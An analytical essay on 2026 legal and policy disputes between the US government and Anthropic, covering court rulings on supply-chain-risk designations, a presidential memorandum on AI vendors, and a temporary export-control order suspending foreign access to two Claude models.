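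The two courts were interpreting different definitions. The 2010 law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its use. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intentions, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can therefore be a supply chain risk.

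| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
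| Result | Ended the 2010-law designation, the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic and most agencies' bans on Claude | Claude stays out of the department's systems, including those that contractors supply |

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" had to involve deception, because it follows words such as "sabotage" in the law. She pointed out that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the defence secretary and being treated as a national security threat. This is a strong objection to the majority's reading, because almost every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so a secretary could use the law against any of them.

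The two courts disagree more directly about why the government acted than about the 2010 law, on which the majority did not say Lin was wrong. Lin's explanation fits the evidence better for the ban on all business with Anthropic, since a disagreement over contract terms doesn't require punishing the company's unrelated customers. The narrower decision to remove Claude from military systems is easier to defend as a response to Anthropic's refusal.

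On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, Claude remains excluded under the 2018 law, and either side could keep appealing for years.

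### The new rules for AI vendors

While the courts were considering the contract dispute, Trump made the Pentagon's position a general policy. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, he ordered security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their AI. Under the memorandum, vendors also cannot disable or change a model they have supplied unless the government approves. It repealed the rights protections in NSM-25 as well, so "lawful" use now covers more than it did when Anthropic first agreed to its contract terms.

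Ending a contract is a much milder penalty than the one Hegseth chose. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas the company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the consequences of working with it. Most of the government's leverage came from frightening Anthropic's other customers, and Lin struck that part down. Her ruling still allows the department to end a contract, since she stressed that it could pick any AI vendor it liked.

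A company with many private customers can therefore afford to lose the contract. A smaller company that depends on defence work may not be able to, so it now has a reason to drop its safety limits before the government asks it to.

The rule against disabling or changing models has a sensible purpose, since soldiers need to know that a system will behave the way it did when they trained with it. The rule should also make little difference to Anthropic if, as the company showed in court, it can't alter an installed model anyway. But if a vendor discovered that a model leaks secrets when a question is phrased in a certain way, it would need permission to withdraw or replace the model, and officials in the middle of an operation might prefer to wait. An approval process that took hours would handle this much better than one that took weeks.

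### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, a week after Trump signed the memorandum, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. The company turned both off for everyone. A company that sells access over the internet can't easily check each customer's nationality, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

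The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported "jailbreaks", tricks that get around a model's safeguards against misuse. It called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing them down, but officials gave the public no evidence to judge its claims.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the Commerce Department most likely issued the directive under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. These letters usually concern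 particular customers, and an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

Export law can apply to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which covers the release of technology and source code. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague, the law treats this as an export to India, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. The rule does not fit chatbots well, since a customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The government could argue that some answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, are themselves controlled technology, but that argument supports blocking those answers better than it supports blocking all use by foreigners.

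Anthropic would also have had more trouble challenging this order than the Pentagon's. The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary government decisions, helped Anthropic win in California, but the export law exempts most decisions made under it from that act. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim. No court ruled on the question because the department lifted the order on June 30.

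### An override, an emergency brake or a personal quarrel

Anthropic still has its two safety limits, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude. The two disputes therefore don't prove that security powers override a company's safety limits, as critics of security agencies might claim. But Anthropic's limits no longer restrain the Pentagon, which can buy from companies with fewer objections. One company's refusal can't keep AI out of autonomous weapons unless its competitors refuse too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, though their employers were selling to the Pentagon.

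Supporters of a strong government role can point to the June order as an emergency brake that worked. Officials believed that two powerful models were unsafe, and very soon nobody outside Anthropic could use them. The Commerce Department, a civilian body, issued the order, so a security agency need not hold this power.

The order was oddly designed as a safety measure, though. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using a jailbroken model while cutting off a Canadian hospital. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic turned the models off completely. If other companies' models had the same weaknesses, as Anthropic said, shutting off one company's models did little to make the public safer. The order succeeded only if the models were safer on June 30 than on June 12, and lifting it doesn't show that they were. Just Security expected more private, one-off orders like this unless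 the government adopted broader safety rules.

The third possibility is that both disputes were particular to this administration. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of it. Officials also didn't act as if they feared sabotage. By April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and the NSA was already using it. The motive for the export order is less clear. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because of the earlier quarrel, but a real concern about jailbreaks would also explain the order.

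A different president might have handled Anthropic more calmly, but the powers don't depend on who holds office. Congress passed both 2018 laws largely with foreign threats in mind, and officials used at least one of them, and probably both, against an American company that had asked the US government to be tougher on China. A later president could cancel the vendor rules by signing an order, but every future defence secretary could still rely on the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changed it.
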